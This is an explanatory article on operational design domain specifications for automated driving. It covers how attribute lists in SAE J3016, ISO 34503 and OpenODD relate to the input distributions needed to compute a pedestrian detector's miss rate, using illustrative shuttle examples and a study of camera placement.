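# Operational design domain specifications and the distribution of sensor inputs in automated driving

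## What an operational design domain is, and why a failure rate needs an input distribution

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle, without a human driving, under stated conditions. Its operational design domain (ODD) is those conditions, meaning the kinds of road, weather, light and traffic its developers designed it for. Both a driverless shuttle on a few city streets and a motorway system that a driver may switch on only in a traffic jam have an ODD. Developers write the ODD down in a specification, and much of the later argument about whether the vehicle is safe enough refers to it.

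The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. It defines six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a person still drives, with more or less help. From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system (ADS) does the whole driving task while it is switched on. A Level 3 system may prompt a person to take over, a Level 4 system must manage without a person inside its operational design domain (ODD), and a Level 5 system has no ODD limits.

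An ADS has to find the people and vehicles around it, and many developers use a neural network on camera images for this. Engineers train the network on images in which people have marked every pedestrian, cyclist and car, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the marks. On the road, the camera delivers new images many times a second, and for each one the network returns a list of objects with their classes and positions. If a pedestrian is standing in the road and isn't on the list, the network has missed her. Developers can't tell from the code when this will happen, because nobody wrote a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. They have to count the misses in tests and express the count as a rate.

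### What the definition covers

SAE defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a given driving automation system, or a feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These can be conditions such as limits on weather, place and time of day, or road and traffic features that must be present or absent. SAE's examples include a military-base vehicle that runs only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph, and a truck that collects parts at a seaport and takes them along one fixed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

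The April 2021 edition was still the latest in SAE International's catalogue in March 2026. ISO and SAE publish a technically equivalent text as *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). They opened a project for its successor in August 2023, but the 2021 edition was still the one on sale in July 2026.

A feature has only one ODD, even if many variables describe it, and the feature works as designed only when all of those variables are within their limits at the same time. The manufacturer sets the limits, usually according to what the technology can do, but SAE notes that they may also reflect business reasons such as revenue. So the system doesn't necessarily perform worse just outside its ODD, and some conditions inside the ODD may be harder for it than others.

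The border of an ODD is not perfectly sharp on the road either. SAE describes a Level 3 motorway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. If the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature uses its map and the car in front to keep going, and this doesn't have to count as leaving the ODD. When the lines vanish for longer, the feature prompts the person to take over.

The main use of an ODD is to limit what anyone has to prove about a vehicle's safety. Popov (2026) says in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* that, except at Level 5, nobody can justify a claim that a vehicle is safe in all conditions, but a claim for one given ODD is feasible. An ODD also tells users and regulators where the system works. The limits can be tight. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the Level 3 systems on German cars until recently worked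 only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. Buyers would want to know these limits, since such a system costs €6,000 to €7,000.

SAE expects makers to pass on such limits, for instance in the owner's manual. China is making this a legal requirement through a safety standard, whose release China Daily reported in August 2026 (*Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems*). The standard applies to Levels 3 and 4 from July 2027 and will require makers to explain a system's abilities, its limits and the driver's role in the manual, on their websites and on the car's screen, according to the Russian car site Motorpage (*Китай вводит единые требования безопасности для беспилотных автомобилей*).

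For all these purposes, it is enough to know whether the shuttle may run on this street in this weather. A failure rate is different because it depends on how often the shuttle encounters each condition.

### Which 1,000 pedestrians?

A hypothetical urban shuttle has a forward camera and a pedestrian detector. Its developer reports that the detector "misses 2 pedestrians in 1,000" (all figures in this example are illustrative).

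The 1,000 could count images or people. Someone who crosses in front of the shuttle appears in dozens of images, and a detector can miss her in two of them and still report her in time. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives an example from aviation, a camera system that warns pilots of No Entry signs on an airfield. The software checks the network's output on 12 images and confirms a sign only if the network detects it in enough of them, so the miss rate per image differs from the miss rate per sign. The permitted failure rate also depends on how many signs the aircraft encounters. The calculation starts from a budget of 4 failures in 10,000 flights and halves it, on the assumption that an aircraft encounters two such signs on an average four-hour flight.

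For the shuttle, let the unit be an encounter: one pedestrian coming near the shuttle's path once. A miss is an encounter in which the detector doesn't report the pedestrian in time to brake. That settles the unit but not the claim. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that every encounter happens either on a dry road by day or on a wet road at night, and that the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in the first case and 11 in 1,000 in the second. Two mixes of 10,000 encounters then give these long-run averages (illustrative figures):

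| | Dry road, day | Wet road, night | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test | 9 misses in 9,000 | 11 misses in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Winter service | 6 misses in 6,000 | 44 misses in 4,000 | 5 in 1,000 |

The detector and the ODD are the same in both rows. The developer's figure was correct for the test but is wrong by a factor of two and a half for the winter. Someone who knows the two miss rates and the ODD specification, but not the mix, can say only that the overall rate is between 1 and 11 in 1,000.

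An operational design domain specification is like a café menu, which lists what customers can order but not how often they order it. In probability terms, the menu gives the support, the set of things that can occur. The distribution gives a probability to each possible order, down to an oat-milk flat white without a lid, and a year of till receipts comes close to it. To plan shifts, the owner needs less detail and can use an operational profile, which gives a probability to each class of use, such as 60% coffee, 25% tea and 15% food. If the machine scalds the milk in one cappuccino out of 50, the owner can't work out from the menu how many customers will complain today.

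An ODD specification is much like the menu, except that it may allow conditions that never come up on a particular route. The classes for a vehicle are combinations of conditions, such as "wet road, night". These combinations are called cells, and the probability of a cell is its weight. For the winter service in the example, the two weights are 0.6 and 0.4.

The mix matters this much because of how a trained network behaves. Once training is over the network no longer changes, as Pai points out, and the same input always produces the same answer, right or wrong. There is no dice roll inside it. All the chance in a failure rate comes from which inputs turn up, and Pai's definition of the failure probability makes this explicit:

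$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

Here $x$ runs over all possible inputs, $\Pr(x)$ is the probability that $x$ occurs in use, and $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the model $f$ gets $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets $x$ right. For the shuttle, $x$ can be the whole run of images from one encounter, and $f$ can be the detector's verdict on it. A detector that errs on a single $x$ out of billions can have a failure probability near 0 or near 1, depending on how often that $x$ occurs. The set of all $\Pr(x)$ is the input distribution, and the sum is undefined without it.

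Pai calls a careful account of these probabilities a key requirement when defining the ODD. This is stricter than SAE's definition, which covers the conditions in which a vehicle operates and doesn't require frequencies. Pai instead uses "ODD" for the description of a model's input space. Two engineers who both say they have specified the ODD can therefore have written rather different documents.

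Popov does the same sum over cells, with accidents per mile in place of misses per encounter. He multiplies the accident probability in each operating condition by the weight of that condition and adds the results. On this view, a vehicle has an accident rate only for a given profile. In Popov's worked example, five vehicles of the same make drive 100 miles each across five operating conditions. One of them spends 7 of its miles in the first condition and another spends 45. The maker can average over the fleet, but that average would be wrong for the owner of either car. Popov calls it poor practice to leave the profile out, and remarks that an artifact no one uses is the safest and most reliable.

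An operator can estimate the shuttle's miss rate without specifying an input distribution by counting encounters and misses in a random sample of real service, because the sample already reflects the mix of conditions in that service. If the operator then adds evening runs or moves the shuttle to a rainier city, the old rate no longer applies, and nobody can correct it without separate figures for each condition. The operator also needs a figure before the first day of service, when no such sample exists.

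### From the street to the pixels

"Wet road, night" describes conditions on a street, but a detector receives an array of pixel values, so its input distribution has to be defined over such arrays. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), by Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch, explains how the street conditions relate to the pixel values.

They start from a set of properties of the world, such as the weather, the features of the road and the road users on it. How often these properties occur is the ODD distribution. Each sensor then has a sensor data distribution: how often particular pixel arrays (or, for a laser scanner, particular clouds of measured points) occur, together with the correct labels for them, given the state of the world. The word "given" is important. The second distribution is conditional on the world, so one needs both to find out how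 often an input turns up. With $w$ for a state of the world, the failure probability becomes

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{w} \Pr(w) \sum_{x} \Pr(x \mid w)\,\mathbf{1}_f(x)$$

The inner sum is the failure rate in one state of the world, and the outer sum weights these rates by how often each state occurs. If $w$ stands for a whole cell, this is the same as Popov's calculation. The figure of 11 in 1,000 for wet roads at night therefore depends on both the detector and the mix of conditions within that cell, including lit and unlit crossings, dark and pale coats, and clean and dirty lenses.

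If the shuttle carried a laser scanner next to its camera, both sensors would pass the same pedestrians in the same rain and so share one ODD distribution, but their data would have little in common. At a wet crossing at night, the camera records dark pixels with smears of reflected headlamps, while the scanner sends out its own light and returns distances that hardly depend on the street lamps. Two cameras of the same model can also differ, because sensors age. A developer who replaces the camera can keep everything known about the streets but has to determine again what images those streets produce. If a school opens on the route, the developer has to update what is known about the streets instead, because many more children now pass in front of the same camera.

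A developer never has either distribution in full. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the population, which is the actual frequencies in the place of use, from the sample, which is the training, validation and test sets the developer has. A sample can be systematically biased. If the test drivers work office hours, the recordings will contain too little night driving, and more recordings on the same schedule won't correct that.

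An ODD specification can meet SAE's definition without containing any frequencies, so the developer has to get the "ODD distribution" from another source, even though the term may suggest that it is part of the ODD. ISO 34503 and PAS 1883 list attributes for describing the conditions, but no list could specify every pixel, because the number of possible images is practically unlimited. Even a complete input distribution would give only a miss rate, not a risk. Abrecht and colleagues use "risk" to mean exposure times severity, and a miss at walking pace does less harm than one at 30 km/h.

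A claim such as "2 misses in 1,000 within the ODD" needs an input distribution, even though it looks complete, but the document a team already has is often an ODD specification. To find out what is lost by using the specification in place of the distribution, and how much of it can be recovered, one has to write the specification, identify what it leaves open about the images, and then add frequencies to its attributes. The remaining steps are to get from attributes to images, calculate a failure rate from test results, and check in service that the ODD still represents what the cameras receive.

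## Writing the specification: attributes, ranges and exclusions

Developers write an ODD by taking a standard list of attributes, such as road type and rainfall rate, and stating which values of each the system can handle. This avoids the ambiguity of a description like "quiet city streets in decent weather, by day or night". If the shuttle's developer used that description, two engineers might well give a regulator different answers about which streets are quiet and whether drizzle is decent weather.

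The international standard for specifying operational design domains is ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), published in August 2023 mainly for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Developers need its taxonomy, which is a tree of attributes, and its format for writing statements about those attributes.

### The tree of attributes

ISO divides the attributes into three top-level classes. Scenery is everything that stays in place, including traffic lights and movable bridges. Environmental conditions are the weather, the state of the air, light and radio connections. Dynamic elements are the vehicle itself and the road users around it.

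| Class | Main branches in ISO 34503 |
|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones; drivable area (type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges, surface); junctions; basic, special and temporary structures |
| Environmental conditions | Weather (air temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall); particulates; illumination; connectivity |
| Dynamic elements | Traffic agents; subject vehicle |

The branches divide further into things that someone can look up or measure. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, splits the types of drivable area into motorways, radial roads, distributor roads, minor roads, slip roads, parking and shared space, and requires a speed limit for each road type. He measures bends by their radius. Under "zones" he lists school zones and places where dense trees or tall buildings interfere with the positioning signal.

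The British Standards Institution (BSI) published Khastgir's document as PAS 1883:2020, with sponsorship from a UK government centre for automated vehicles. The document contained the taxonomy but left the format of an ODD definition out of its scope. Its content informed ISO 34503, which adds the format. BSI withdrew the 2020 edition on 25 March 2025.

BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is a guide to applying ISO 34503, with more examples and without the parts that the international standard has replaced. Its scope includes detailed examples of how to describe rain and wind in space and time, and extra attributes for types of motor vehicle and vulnerable road users. A contract that cites "PAS 1883" should give the year, because the number previously belonged to a different kind of document.

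### Turning attributes into statements

ISO's definition format has statements that include a condition, statements that exclude one, and conditional statements, which link one attribute to another. In Khastgir's example of a conditional statement, a system may drive at up to 70 mph when it isn't raining and at up to 40 mph when it is.

A developer can choose how far down the taxonomy to specify attributes, but under Khastgir's rules, a developer who picks a high-level attribute must comply with all its sub-attributes, even those not written down. If the shuttle's ODD includes "junctions" without exceptions, the shuttle must handle every kind of roundabout and intersection in the taxonomy.

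The limits also have to be objective. ASAM, an association that writes standards for car-development software, explains in the concept paper for its ODD format, OpenODD, that a program must be able to place every situation either inside or outside the ODD. Fuzzy terms therefore need a number. However, the paper gives two different thresholds for heavy rain. In one example, heavy rain starts above 5 mm/h, provided the drops are larger than 1 mm. In the list of parameters, taken from an industry lexicon, it starts above 7.6 mm/h. Rain falling at 6 mm/h could be heavy under the first definition but would be moderate under the second.

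ASAM describes two modes for handling conditions that the developer didn't mention. In restrictive mode, everything unmentioned is outside the ODD, and in permissive mode it is inside as long as the taxonomy contains it. Suppose a taxonomy lists thunderstorms and light, medium and heavy rain, and its maintainers later add "cloudburst". A restrictive ODD still excludes cloudbursts, but a permissive one now includes them, although nobody has edited the ODD or tested the vehicle in a cloudburst.

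ASAM recommends considering the restrictive mode, which excludes anything the specification doesn't mention, for an ODD as a whole. This mode fits SAE International's definition better, because developers can't design a system specifically for a condition they didn't foresee. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) makes the opposite assumption, so a system may drive on all road types if its specification doesn't mention them. The same short specification can therefore permit almost everything or almost nothing, and its author has to state which mode applies.

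Even the restrictive mode can't be taken quite literally. Every real street contains something that no taxonomy names, such as a pedestrian's umbrella or a dropped glove, so a strict reading would put every street outside the ODD. In practice, a restrictive ODD can exclude only things the taxonomy names.

### A short ODD for the shuttle

Here is an ODD for the urban shuttle, written in restrictive mode with illustrative values. A full version would also need lines for junctions, wind, air temperature and much else, which are taken as given here. The line for fog is left out on purpose.

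| Attribute | Inside the ODD |
|---|---|
| Road type | Minor roads and distributor roads |
| Posted speed limit | Up to 30 km/h |
| Road surface | Dry or wet, without ice or snow |
| Rainfall | 0 to 7.6 mm/h |
| Snowfall | None |
| Illumination | Day (sun above the horizon) and night (sun below it) |
| Traffic agents | Pedestrians, cyclists and motor vehicles, present or absent |
| Shuttle's own speed | Up to 30 km/h, but up to 20 km/h if rainfall exceeds 2.5 mm/h |

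The ODD includes both day and night, so the definition of day does not affect its boundary. But anyone who later counts encounters in the cell "wet road, night" will need that definition, because without it they could classify twilight however they prefer.

Shakeri, at the German Aerospace Center, explains what such a table means mathematically. Each attribute has a set of possible values. The operational domain (OD) is the set of all combinations of these values, one from each attribute. A statement compares an attribute with a value, for instance "rainfall is at most 7.6 mm/h", and is true or false at a given time and place. The specification joins the statements with "and", and the ODD is the subset of combinations that make it true:

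$$\text{ODD} = \{\, c \in \text{OD} : \text{Spec}(c) = \text{true} \,\}$$

With rainfall $r$ in mm/h and the shuttle's speed $v$ in km/h, part of its specification reads

$$\text{Spec} = (r \le 7.6) \wedge (v \le 30) \wedge \neg(r > 2.5 \wedge v > 20) \wedge \dots$$

where $\wedge$ stands for "and" and $\neg$ for "not". The third bracket is the conditional speed limit. Shakeri leaves conditional statements to later work, but his "and" and "not" are already enough to write this one.

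He also distinguishes the ODD from the ODD specification, terms that engineers often use interchangeably. The shuttle's ODD has infinitely many elements because rainfall can take any value up to 7.6 mm/h, but its specification fits in an eight-row table.

Judging a situation then means filling in its values and checking the statements one by one. A single false statement is enough to put the situation outside (illustrative cases):

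| Situation | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minor road with a 30 km/h limit, dry, noon, shuttle at 25 km/h, pedestrian at the kerb | Inside | Every statement is true |
| Same road, wet, 10 p.m., rain at 4 mm/h, shuttle at 18 km/h, pedestrian crossing | Inside | Every statement is true |
| Same wet night, shuttle at 28 km/h | Outside | Above 2.5 mm/h of rain, the shuttle may drive at up to 20 km/h |
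| Same wet night, rain at 9 mm/h, shuttle at 18 km/h | Outside | Rainfall exceeds 7.6 mm/h |
| Same road, dry, morning fog, shuttle at 15 km/h | Outside | No statement includes fog |

The shuttle can get back into its ODD by braking in the third case, but not in the fourth or fifth, where it has to stop safely or wait for the weather to change. If the developer had chosen permissive mode, the foggy morning would have been inside the ODD without any change to the table.

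Conditions are either inside the ODD or outside it, with no degrees in between. The shuttle's detector misses far more pedestrians on wet roads at night than on dry roads by day, but both conditions count equally as inside the ODD.

The number of attribute combinations in an ODD doesn't show how much of a vehicle's driving falls within it. Shakeri illustrates the operational domain with two attributes, road type (motorway, regional or rural) and pedestrians (present or absent), which give six combinations. His example system is allowed to operate only on motorways without pedestrians, so its ODD contains one of the six. That combination could account for nearly all of a vehicle's driving or none of it.

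### The place of use and the present moment

An ODD describes the conditions a system can handle, and ISO has other terms for the conditions around it. "Operational domain" is the general term for any set of operating conditions, including artificial ones for testing. The target operational domain (TOD) is the set of conditions where an ADS will be deployed. For the shuttle, this means the streets the city wants it to serve, including their traffic and weather over the year. The current operational domain (COD) is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment, such as one row of the table of situations. While driving, the shuttle has to keep checking that its COD is inside its ODD.

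ISO is inconsistent about whether the TOD contains the ODD or the ODD contains the TOD. It first expects the TOD often to be a superset of the ODD, then a few lines later expects the ODD in general to be a superset of the TOD, and then allows for both. Neither has to be true for the shuttle. Its ODD allows distributor roads, which the route may not have, and its TOD includes a few snowy days, which the ODD excludes.

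ASAM's concept paper compares the requirements of an invented city with the capabilities of an invented vehicle. An automated vehicle in the city must handle dense traffic at up to 60 km/h, all road users except lorries, and sun, fog, rain and snow. The invented vehicle has a top speed of 50 km/h and can handle traffic of up to medium density, without cyclists, in sun or rain. Its lower top speed is not a problem, because a vehicle can cope with traffic that is faster than itself. However, it cannot handle dense traffic, cyclists, fog or snow, so it may not drive itself in that city.

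The comparison gives the city a clear answer and a list of what the manufacturer would have to improve. But the answer would be the same whether snow fell there for two months every winter or for one hour in ten years.

ISO also acknowledges that, in all practical cases, an ODD definition won't cover every attribute or occurrence in a TOD. It concludes that the boundary has to be objective and that the ADS needs fallback manoeuvres, such as stopping safely, for when it leaves its ODD. This is sensible but incomplete, because a vehicle can respond only to an exit it detects, and checking the listed attributes won't reveal a condition that isn't among them.

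ASAM also accepts that no taxonomy can be exhaustive and settles for relative completeness, which means that the developer classifies every attribute in a given taxonomy as inside or outside the ODD. The shuttle's specification could be complete in this sense and still have no entry for a pedestrian's dark coat.

### The case for attribute lists

Developers use attribute lists despite these gaps partly because people outside the development team can read them. Khastgir gives the example of a city council that writes an ODD into its procurement documents. A councillor can discuss whether a shuttle that stops at 7.6 mm/h of rain is good enough for the town, which she couldn't do if the ODD were a probability distribution over images.

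The same list of attributes applies to systems with different sensors. It describes rain in millimetres per hour regardless of whether a vehicle uses cameras, laser scanners or both, so a council inviting bids can write its requirements once. For a related reason, Shakeri thinks the "ODD taxonomy" in ISO 34503 should be called a taxonomy of the operational domain. It classifies attributes of the world, whereas an ODD belongs to one system and can change whenever its engineers change a sensor.

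Test engineers use the list to plan and sort their tests. ISO distinguishes an ODD from a scenario, which adds behaviour to the conditions. "Pedestrians may be present" belongs in an ODD, and "a child runs out from behind a parked van" in a scenario. Engineers have to compare their test scenarios with the ODD to see how much of it the tests cover. ISO also considers it important to test scenarios outside the ODD, to make sure nobody can misuse the system where it wasn't meant to work.

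Computers can do much of this checking if the ODD is in a format they can read, such as OpenODD. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0, still the current version, on 3 April 2025. It consists of a data model for ODDs and for operational, target and current domains, with instructions for writing them in YAML (a plain text format), in spreadsheets or in the scenario language OpenSCENARIO DSL. A tool can translate a specification between these formats. Andreas Richter of Volkswagen called the model "taxonomy-agnostic" at ASAM's 2026 technical seminar, as ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported.

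If two ODDs are written in such a format, a program can find their overlap or detect a contradiction, but it can't check whether the author wrote down the right limit. In ASAM's earlier concept paper, one example defines "too cold" as below 20 °C in the first of two proposed notations and below −20 °C in the second. A vehicle would enforce either limit as written, and the first would prevent it from driving in mild weather.

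### Is there a field for frequency?

The mode, the limits and the conditional statements all concern which conditions may occur. Calculating a failure rate also requires weights, and it would be convenient to keep them in the same document.

ISO 34503 defines the operational, target and current domains each as a set of operating conditions. A condition either belongs to a set or doesn't, and the basic definitions don't cover how often it occurs. None of the headings in the standard's clauses on attributes and the definition format is about frequency, probability or exposure. Khastgir's general requirements for an ODD definition don't include frequencies either, and in a note to his taxonomy he treats all attributes as equally important.

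ASAM takes parameters such as the density of road users and the flow rate of traffic from PAS 1883:2020. These describe how busy a street is at a given moment, but they can be mistaken for measures of how often it is that busy. If a specification allows up to 30 pedestrians within view, a reader can't tell from that limit whether that many appear every lunchtime or once a year.

ASAM's concept paper describes planned optional extensions for probability and exposure, which would let a developer record how often a class of conditions inside the ODD occurs in average driving. The numbers would come from outside sources, such as weather statistics or labelled test drives. ASAM's summary of version 1.0.0 mentions taxonomies and rules for inclusion and exclusion, but not exposure, so a developer should check that the data model has a suitable field before relying on one. The developer can also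 keep the frequencies in a separate file, as long as it uses the same attributes and limits as the ODD specification.

### Difficulties in practice

One person could invent the shuttle's whole table, but in a real project a carmaker, its suppliers and several teams have to agree on it. In *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) studied how this works for perception systems that use machine learning. They interviewed 13 people for about an hour each: seven at suppliers in Sweden and the United States, four at carmakers, one at a Japanese research company and one at the Swedish Transport Administration. Four of the interviewees then formed a focus group, and the paper reports the problems that a majority of the group confirmed.

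Interviewees found it unclear what phrases such as "in good weather conditions" cover, which also made ODD descriptions hard to compare. All of them complained that ODDs had no standard format. Most thought SAE's definition was incomplete, mainly because it leaves out the vehicle's internal state, such as what its sensors can do. ISO has since addressed such matters in an annex on "operational design conditions".

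The interviewees disagreed on where to begin. One described starting with a use case, exploring its context and deriving the ODD from that. Another started with an ODD, derived use cases from it and then adjusted both until they matched. Either way, it was hard to know when the ODD was finished, because no one had a method for showing that it was complete. Developers therefore tended to begin with a very narrow ODD and extend it in small steps, each after a new proof of safety, which could make development and testing unnecessarily long.

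Other problems came from how the companies divided the work. The engineers who built the functions often had no part in defining the context and misunderstood what others had written. Teams also made assumptions about the context without recording them as assumptions, so later readers couldn't tell them from facts. For the shuttle, if someone assumes that the street lamps always work but leaves this out of the document, the person who collects night images has no reason to look for a street where the lamps are out.

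The study drew on 13 interviews, mostly at one supplier, so it shows what kinds of problem occur but not how common they are across the industry. It also came out before ISO 34503 and OpenODD 1.0.0, so the complaint about a missing standard applies less now. But Richter told the 2026 seminar that the industry still isn't always clear about the terms "ODD", "taxonomy", "service area" and "scenarios".

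Heyn and colleagues observe that when a team chooses the data to train and validate a network, it limits the network to the contexts in those data, often without meaning to. This would remain a problem even with perfect terminology. For example, the shuttle's ODD allows rain of up to 7.6 mm/h. If it never rained harder than 3 mm/h while the team was recording (another illustrative figure), the network has had no training on rain between 3 and 7.6 mm/h, and nobody could learn this from the specification.

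## What an attribute list leaves open about the images a camera receives

The urban shuttle's ODD specification has eight rows, but each image from its camera contains millions of numbers. In Shakeri's example with two attributes, the full description of a situation is "motorway, no pedestrians". A colour image of that situation with 1920 × 1080 pixels would contain 6,220,800 numbers, three for each pixel.

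Two entries can't determine six million numbers, but a failure rate may not need all of them. To find out what it does need, one can write the input distribution as a sum over cells:

$$\Pr(x) = \sum_{c} \Pr(c)\,\Pr(x \mid c)$$

Here $\Pr(c)$ is the weight of cell $c$, and $\Pr(x \mid c)$ is the probability that an encounter from that cell produces the input $x$, which is again the whole run of images from one encounter. The formula sums over the cells because several of them can produce the same input. For example, a muddy lens produces much the same brown images on a wet road as on a dry one.

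As with the states of the world earlier, the overall failure rate is then a weighted average, here of the miss rates $m_c$ of the cells:

$$m_c = \sum_{x} \Pr(x \mid c)\,\mathbf{1}_f(x), \qquad \Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{c} \Pr(c)\,m_c$$

An ODD specification defines only which cells are allowed. If the shuttle never leaves its ODD, all other cells have a weight of 0. The developer still doesn't know the weights of the allowed cells or what the images within each cell look like. The attributes may also leave out something that affects the detector's performance, because nobody thought to list it.

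### Two fleets with the same specification

The shuttle example now has four cells instead of two. Two operators buy the same shuttle, with the same detector and ODD. Fleet A carries office workers in a fairly dry town, mostly by day. Fleet B serves a railway station and several restaurants in a rainier town until late in the evening. All figures are illustrative, and misses are per 1,000 pedestrian encounters.

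| Cell | Misses per 1,000 | Weight in fleet A | Weight in fleet B | Contribution in A | Contribution in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, day | 1 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Wet road, day | 3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Dry road, night | 5 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1.75 |
| Wet road, night | 20 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| All encounters | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.35 | 5.55 |

Fleet B misses more than twice as many pedestrians per 1,000 encounters as fleet A, although neither fleet leaves the ODD. Wet nights account for 3% of encounters and a quarter of misses in fleet A, compared with 15% of encounters and more than half of misses in fleet B.

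Without the weights, the ODD and the miss rates give only a range for the overall miss rate, as in the two-cell example. Here the rate would be 1 in 1,000 for a fleet that ran only on dry days and 20 in 1,000 for one that ran only on wet nights.

Although nobody can calculate the failure rate from the ODD, the developer can still use it to lower the top of this range. If the ODD excluded wet nights, the overall rate could be at most 5 in 1,000, but the shuttles would have to stay in the depot on those nights. With the remaining weights scaled up to add to 1, fleet A would miss 1.8 in 1,000 and fleet B 3.0.

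### Headlight glare

Even if fleet B's operator has measured all four weights exactly, for instance from weather records and pedestrian counts, the total of 5.55 may still be wrong, because the figure for wet nights is an average over very different encounters.

On a wet road at night, the headlights of an oncoming car can wash out part of the image, both directly and by reflection from the road. Glare isn't an attribute in the shuttle's ODD specification. Say that the detector misses 10 pedestrians in 1,000 wet-night encounters without glare and 60 in 1,000 with it (illustrative figures). If $g$ is the share of wet-night encounters with glare, the miss rate of the cell per 1,000 is

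$$10\,(1-g) + 60\,g = 10 + 50\,g$$

Glare in 20% of encounters gives the 20 misses in the table, and glare in 60% gives 40. The simpler two-cell example used 11 misses for wet nights, which corresponds to glare in 2% of encounters. The share could easily differ between two routes. A shuttle on a busy two-way road meets many more oncoming cars than one on a one-way street, even if both are driving on a wet road at night with a 30 km/h limit.

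If the developer tested with 20% glare and fleet B then encounters 60%, fleet B will miss 8.55 pedestrians in 1,000 instead of 5.55, even though its operator had the right ODD and weights and the detector hasn't changed. For fleet A, the same change in glare raises misses only from 2.35 to 2.95 in 1,000, because few of its encounters happen on wet nights.

A property missing from the list distorts the estimated miss rate only if it affects how often the detector misses and, within the same cell, is more or less common in service than in the test. Kerbstone colour could vary widely from town to town without affecting the miss rate if the detector doesn't react to it. Glare would not distort the estimate if it happened to be as common in the test as in service.

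Any engineer who has driven on a wet night could have thought to add glare to the list. So one option is to extend the list until nothing important is missing.

### How long the list would have to be

A specification with 20 attributes and 4 permitted values for each has $4^{20}$, or about $10^{12}$, possible combinations, too many to test one by one. At one encounter per second, a developer would need about 35,000 years to record each combination once.

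Yet these cells are very coarse compared with the images. Each of the 6,220,800 numbers in a 1920 × 1080 colour image typically has 256 possible values, so there are $256^{6{,}220{,}800}$ possible images, or about $10^{15\text{ million}}$. Dividing them among $10^{12}$ cells reduces the exponent by only 12. To give every possible image its own cell, the specification would need almost 25 million attributes with four values each. This count exaggerates the problem, because most of these images are random noise that no camera on a street will ever record, but the streets of one town still produce more different images than anyone could list.

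Abrecht and colleagues argue that engineers can specify an ODD only to a highly limited degree. How much detail a description needs depends on its purpose. In their example, an engineer working on route planning can describe an intersection by its lanes, traffic lights, signs and road users. For a camera-based detector, the description also needs the illumination, the weather, and the colour and texture of everything in view.

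Engineers cannot write a detailed specification at the level of individual pixels, so they have to use terms for things people can name, such as "wet road" or "cyclist". Abrecht and colleagues conclude that even the ODD distribution, which includes frequencies, can only describe the relevant part of the world coarsely and approximately. They add that determining the set of all relevant properties is practically impossible.

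They still want developers to use the specification to plan where and when to record, and then to rely on real scenes for the details that nobody specified. So they favour recording in many different real situations over using test tracks and synthetic images. A test track may have the right road surface and light, but it won't have the bins, posters and shop windows of a real street unless somebody puts them there.

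An attribute list doesn't have to distinguish between two images if the detector handles both equally well. If the listed attributes captured everything that changes the miss rate, each $m_c$ would be the same in every town, even if all other details varied freely. Twenty well-chosen attributes might then be enough, however many images there are. The argument therefore depends on the other claim, that nobody can determine all the relevant properties.

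The brittleness of neural networks, which Abrecht and colleagues discuss separately, makes this claim more plausible. A small change to an image that makes no difference to a person can completely change a network's output. In one example they cite, researchers pasted a guitar onto a picture of a monkey, and a network then detected the monkey as a person. A list of relevant properties for that network would have to include the presence of guitars. Abrecht and colleagues also note that neural networks suit problems that nobody can specify in detail. An engineer who could list every relevant visual property in advance would have less need for a neural network.

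These are good reasons to doubt that a complete list is possible, but they don't show how much a typical incomplete list misses. To measure that, researchers need to run experiments where they keep the listed attributes the same, change something else, and check whether detection gets worse.

### The same scenes from lower cameras

Cars of different shapes carry their cameras in different places. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (Embacher, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) studied how this affects detectors that locate objects around a car from six camera images. The team, mostly from Mercedes-Benz, used the driving simulator CARLA to record each scene simultaneously from two sets of cameras on the same virtual car. The first set had positions typical of a sport utility vehicle (SUV). The second imitated a small car, with cameras closer together and 50 cm lower. Both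 sets used the same cameras and recorded the same roads, traffic, weather and light.

They recorded 700 scenes for training and 150 in other simulated towns for testing. Then they trained six types of detector on each set of cameras and tested them on both. They scored the detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a detector finds more of the objects and reports fewer that aren't there. These are the scores on images from the low cameras:

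| Detector | Trained with low cameras | Trained with SUV cameras |
|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 |
| BEVFormer-S | 56.6 | 48.8 |
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 |

Moving the cameras by less than a metre cut StreamPETR's score by two thirds. Across all detectors and both directions, from SUV to small car and back, the average loss was 19.6 points. Because the losses were about equal in both directions, Embacher and colleagues conclude that the detectors had adapted too closely to one camera position. The low position was also slightly harder in itself, because objects on the street hide more of the scene. Detectors trained and tested with the low cameras scored 3.4 points less on average than those trained and tested with the SUV cameras.

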